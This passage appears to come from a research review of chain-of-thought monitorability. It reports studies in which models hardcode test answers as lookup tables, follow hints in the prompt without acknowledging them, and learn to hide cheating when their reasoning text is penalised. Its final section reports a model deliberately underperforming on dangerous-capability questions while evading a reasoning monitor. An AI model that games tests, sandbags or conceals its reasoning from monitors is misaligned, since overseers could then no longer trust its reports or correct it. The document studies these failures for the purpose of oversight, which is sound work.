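The interventions didn't stop this reward hacking, but three of them made it visible. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never contained the lookup table, and the gradient mask did no better. The other three methods made the table appear substantially more often, and CoT Gradient did so most consistently. The larger model showed the same pattern. In one example, the prompt included an instruction not to hardcode the test inputs. The ordinarily trained model wrote about empty lists and error handling, then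 produced a lookup table. The CoT Gradient version wrote similar remarks but included the table in its reasoning before giving it as the answer.

This is useful to a monitor that reads only the reasoning. But the reasoning in that example is largely a draft of the program, with no mention that the model is cheating or why. Anyone who read the final program would find the same table there.

The last experiment tested whether the benefit extends to hints that were absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DAPO-Math problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. They compared only ordinary training and CoT Gradient, because the masks required too much compute. Both models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often.

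With ordinary training, models that followed a hint acknowledged it less and less often in their reasoning as training went on. With CoT Gradient, the rate of explicit acknowledgement stayed stable, and a looser measure of whether the hint appeared in the text reached about 90%. The stable rate is the stronger evidence, since a model that adopts a hinted number is likely to write that number somewhere. CoT Gradient seems to have prevented a decline in acknowledgement, but it didn't make the model any less likely to follow a wrong hint.

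### An answer chosen before the reasoning

Even with a solver that never receives the question, we can't tell whether the model chose the answer before writing. In the earlier example, the professor's guess can lead the model to write the argument about trade routes, and (C) then follows from that argument alone. The guess can no longer affect the answer directly, but the reader still isn't told about it.

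Blocking the answer's attention to the prompt can't stop a model from choosing its answer before it writes the reasoning, because the model must still read the prompt to write that reasoning. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes a related habit, in which a model continues a derivation after it could already state its final answer. The paper uses a probe during reinforcement learning to discourage the extra text, which shortens the reasoning but doesn't reveal what led the model to its answer.

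If a solver computes the answer from code the model writes, a hint in the prompt can change the answer only by changing the code. A researcher who suspects that a professor's opinion in the prompt affected the answer can therefore remove the opinion, ask again and compare the two programs. This check is less reliable with an ordinary model, whose written reasoning might be identical in both cases even though the answers differ. The researcher has to know which part of the prompt to remove, and has to repeat the comparison several times because a model's text also varies by chance.

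Combining the designs could further limit the influence of the professor's opinion. A model could answer subquestions in separate contexts, as in the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, and then give its final answer from those results without the original prompt. The opinion would be absent from both steps, but it could still affect which subquestions the model generates. A model biased toward (C) might generate subquestions about trade routes and none about pilgrims.

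## Can reasoning that drives the answer still mislead its reader?

Even when an answer comes entirely from the reasoning text, a reader may misunderstand how the text led to it, because a model can continue from text that doesn't explain the answer to a reader.

### Notes on a whiteboard

In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues imagine a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person forgets all their work, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results but not the mental arithmetic behind them, and they might use abbreviations that nobody else understands. The person could use these notes to solve the problem, but a visitor reading them could still get the wrong idea of how they did it.

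The visitor might wrongly assume that the notes are complete, as in the earlier Catalan numbers example, or that the words have their usual meaning. Levy and colleagues suggest that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the sentence may play a different part in the computation from the one its English meaning implies.

This is possible, but they don't show that it is common. Some of the earlier evidence points the other way. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy in experiments by Lanham and colleagues, and even GPT-2 could use Llama's reasoning on word problems. One possible reason, according to Levy and colleagues, is that learning from vast amounts of human text inclines models to use words in roughly the ordinary way.

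They also ask whether one text can be both efficient notes for the model and a clear explanation for people. A model could add sentences just for the reader, but if it didn't need them to reach the answer, rewarding correct answers would not keep those sentences accurate.

### Can people tell which sentences matter?

Three of the same researchers, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, had already tested how well people follow a model's reasoning in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025). They used 15 school maths problems that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved every time. To test whether one sentence of the reasoning influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

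Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a target sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the earlier sentence whose deletion would change the target. They also saw how the changed sentence would begin, as a hint.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got half of the questions right. Neither a scientific background nor more time per question helped. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but only 40% of those answers were correct.

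The average hides a large difference between the two models. People scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing, so something in Qwen's text drew them to the wrong sentences. With only 50 questions in total, though, the difference may be partly due to the particular sentences the researchers picked.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model would have begun its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Few readers would guess this, but the test measures how the model moves from one sentence to the next. The researchers didn't measure whether the final answer changed, and on problems this easy it probably seldom would have. Deleting one sentence at a time also misses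 the influence of anything the text states twice, as with the backup copies in the experiments by Kang and colleagues.

### Judged and measured importance

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how each step affects the final answer. They restart the model from just before a step and from just after it, 50 times each, and count how often it reaches the answer it originally gave:

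importance = share reaching that answer after the step − share reaching it from before the step.

In one solution to a geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, a step with an importance of 0. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This time it found a wrong sign, and the share rose from about 52% to about 94%, an importance of 0.42. A reader could not tell from the wording of the two sentences that only the second one mattered.

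Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it very probably changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps were consequential in their main test, which used mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-1.7B with its long reasoning mode switched off.

Du and colleagues used four Qwen language models as readers instead of people, and asked them to rate the importance of every step. Larger models did better, but even the best reached only about a ninth of the score that measurement noise would allow for ranking the consequential steps first. The researchers then trained the same four models on measured importance. The table shows how many of the steps the trained models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. The ceiling is a cautious estimate, so a model can exceed it.

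| Problems | Final answer of the solution | Top-ranked steps that were consequential | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the sets used in training | Incorrect | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| From the sets used in training | Correct | 8–16% | 72% |
| From a new set | Incorrect | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| From a new set | Correct | 18–29% | 56% |

The trained models may have done well on incorrect solutions partly because the consequential step is often easy to find. It is often the step that states the final answer, which the model that wrote the solution sometimes seems to make up at the end. In correct solutions, the trained models mostly failed to find the steps where the writing model worked out how to solve the problem.

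This measure finds the steps that change the model's chance of success, which are not always the steps the answer depends on. In the cafeteria problem, a capable model would almost always subtract 20 from 23, so writing that step barely changes its chance of success and the step's importance is near 0, even though the next step uses the result. Du and colleagues acknowledge this. Importance also depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which a reader can't know from a single chain. A reader could therefore follow the argument and still not know where the model might have gone wrong.

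Du and colleagues also infer more than their measurements show. They conclude that Qwen3-1.7B, with its long reasoning mode on, had effectively solved many problems before it began to write. From the first step onwards, the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer in 61% of its solutions with the mode on, compared with 24% with it off. But they calculated these chances by letting the model reason to the end, so the figures may only show that it reasons more reliably with the mode on.

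### What rewards for correct answers do to the text

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can change how much a reader learns from the reasoning text. Of two studies from February 2026, one found an increase and the other found a decrease.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models on different kinds of task. They then measured monitorability as g-mean², mostly by testing whether a monitor could detect when a hint had changed the answer. The gains below are averages for the two models.

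| Training tasks | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, as it did when Anthropic trained Claude on mathematics and coding. The early figures use the best point in the period, so chance may inflate them a little. Training on instructions with strict constraints helped most at first, and also helped when it came last. After 600 steps on the other three kinds of task, another 600 on instructions raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Among models that hadn't trained on such instructions, being good at following them had little or no link to monitorability. Training only on hard problems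 gave much lower monitorability than training on easy ones (0.21 compared with 0.39 for the DeepSeek model).

The improvement doesn't seem to mean that answers depended more on the reasoning. Monitorability tended to be higher when the model's output was less varied and when the model attended more to the prompt while writing its reasoning and answer, but lower when it attended more to the reasoning while writing its answer. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could score well by attending closely to the prompt while its reasoning is only a rationalisation that looks faithful. Such a model might mention the professor more often without the mention affecting its answer.

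However, attention weights are weak evidence of what a model uses, and another of their tests gave more favourable results. They altered the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it. Versions of Qwen3-4B with higher monitorability also tended to do better on this test, but for the DeepSeek model the relationship varied across question sets.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. They began a model's reasoning with a flawed argument for an answer it had not given before, then let it continue. An output counted as faithful if it met three conditions:

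1. Without the flawed argument, the model's reasoning and answer agree.
2. With the flawed argument, the whole text still hangs together. The model may change its mind, but only if it points out what was wrong.
3. The flawed argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

Across 12 open models and seven kinds of task, 49.7% of outputs failed. The most common reason was a break in the text after the flawed argument, such as the model dropping the argument without explanation. The pass rate was 24% on programming, 28% on mathematics and 70% on legal questions, where more than one position may be defensible.

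Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. Adding reinforcement learning after training on written examples lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B, and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. For MiMo, reinforcement learning without those examples left the rate almost unchanged (59%), so the drop may come from combining the two kinds of training.

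As in the added-mistake test, a model fails the third condition if it openly corrects the flaw and returns to its original answer. Training on correct answers should encourage such corrections, so part of the decline could reflect this good habit. Across the 12 models, though, breaks in the text caused more failures than this condition did.

Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. Training might make a model write about a prompt more consistently, so that a monitor spots hints more easily. The same training might teach the model to drop a bad line of reasoning without saying so, since only the final answer earns a reward. A reader would then find the hint in the text but could mistake an abandoned argument for the one behind the answer.

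### Rewards on the text itself

Developers can also reward or penalise the reasoning text directly. In March 2026, Kaufmann and colleagues classified such rewards by whether they align with the task reward, conflict with it or are orthogonal to it.

Suppose a model must add 15 numbers and earns extra reward for writing every running total. The totals help it find the right answer, so the text reward and the task reward are aligned. A reward for writing in complete sentences is orthogonal to the task reward if the sentences don't affect the model's answers. Now suppose that a model can pass its programming tests most easily with a lookup table, and that training penalises any mention of lookup tables in the reasoning. The model can earn both the task reward and the text reward by using the table without mentioning it, and its reasoning then no longer describes what it does.

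The same penalty would do little harm if lookup tables never passed the tests, because the model would gain nothing by using one. So whether two rewards conflict depends on which shortcuts the task allows, and developers don't always know this in advance. Xiong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues as evidence that penalising unwanted content in the text can train a model to hide it.

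OpenAI has a policy of not training directly on the chains of thought of its leading models, but it accidentally broke that policy by grading some models' reasoning. It investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this conclusion. Its author writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused him.

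### How well can models control their reasoning text?

A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could make that reasoning misleading, even without being trained to do so. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested how well models can exercise this control. It added instructions about the reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters, to existing test questions, creating more than 13,000 tasks. The 13 models followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway.

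Larger models had somewhat more control, and all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score slightly. In one small model, reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced control more than tenfold, although OpenAI later found that such training can also increase it. OpenAI considered the low scores reassuring but didn't know why they were low or whether they would stay low. It also noted that following a user's formatting instruction is only a proxy for the main concern, whether a model with harmful aims could keep them out of its reasoning.

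The scores later rose. In September 2026, OpenAI reported results for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because longer chains are harder to control.

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures cover only question-answering tasks and one range of lengths, so they aren't directly comparable with the March range. But the test was the same for all three models, and Astra's advantage appeared with every type of instruction. The UK's AI Security Institute measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol on its own test.

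Greater control also made a difference when OpenAI told the models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities without getting caught. A monitor that read only the reasoning detected nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. Mentioning the monitor in the prompt without asking Astra to evade it made little difference to the monitor's performance.

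OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that evasion may be a risk mostly in tasks that need little reasoning, which is consistent with the earlier test with hidden mathematics problems.

A model's reasoning can also become harder to understand without anyone asking for it. The AI Security Institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. Its reasoning was generally understandable but contained more phrases with no clear meaning, though some would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. These tests covered only single exchanges, but the institute also saw early signs that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible later in a long task.
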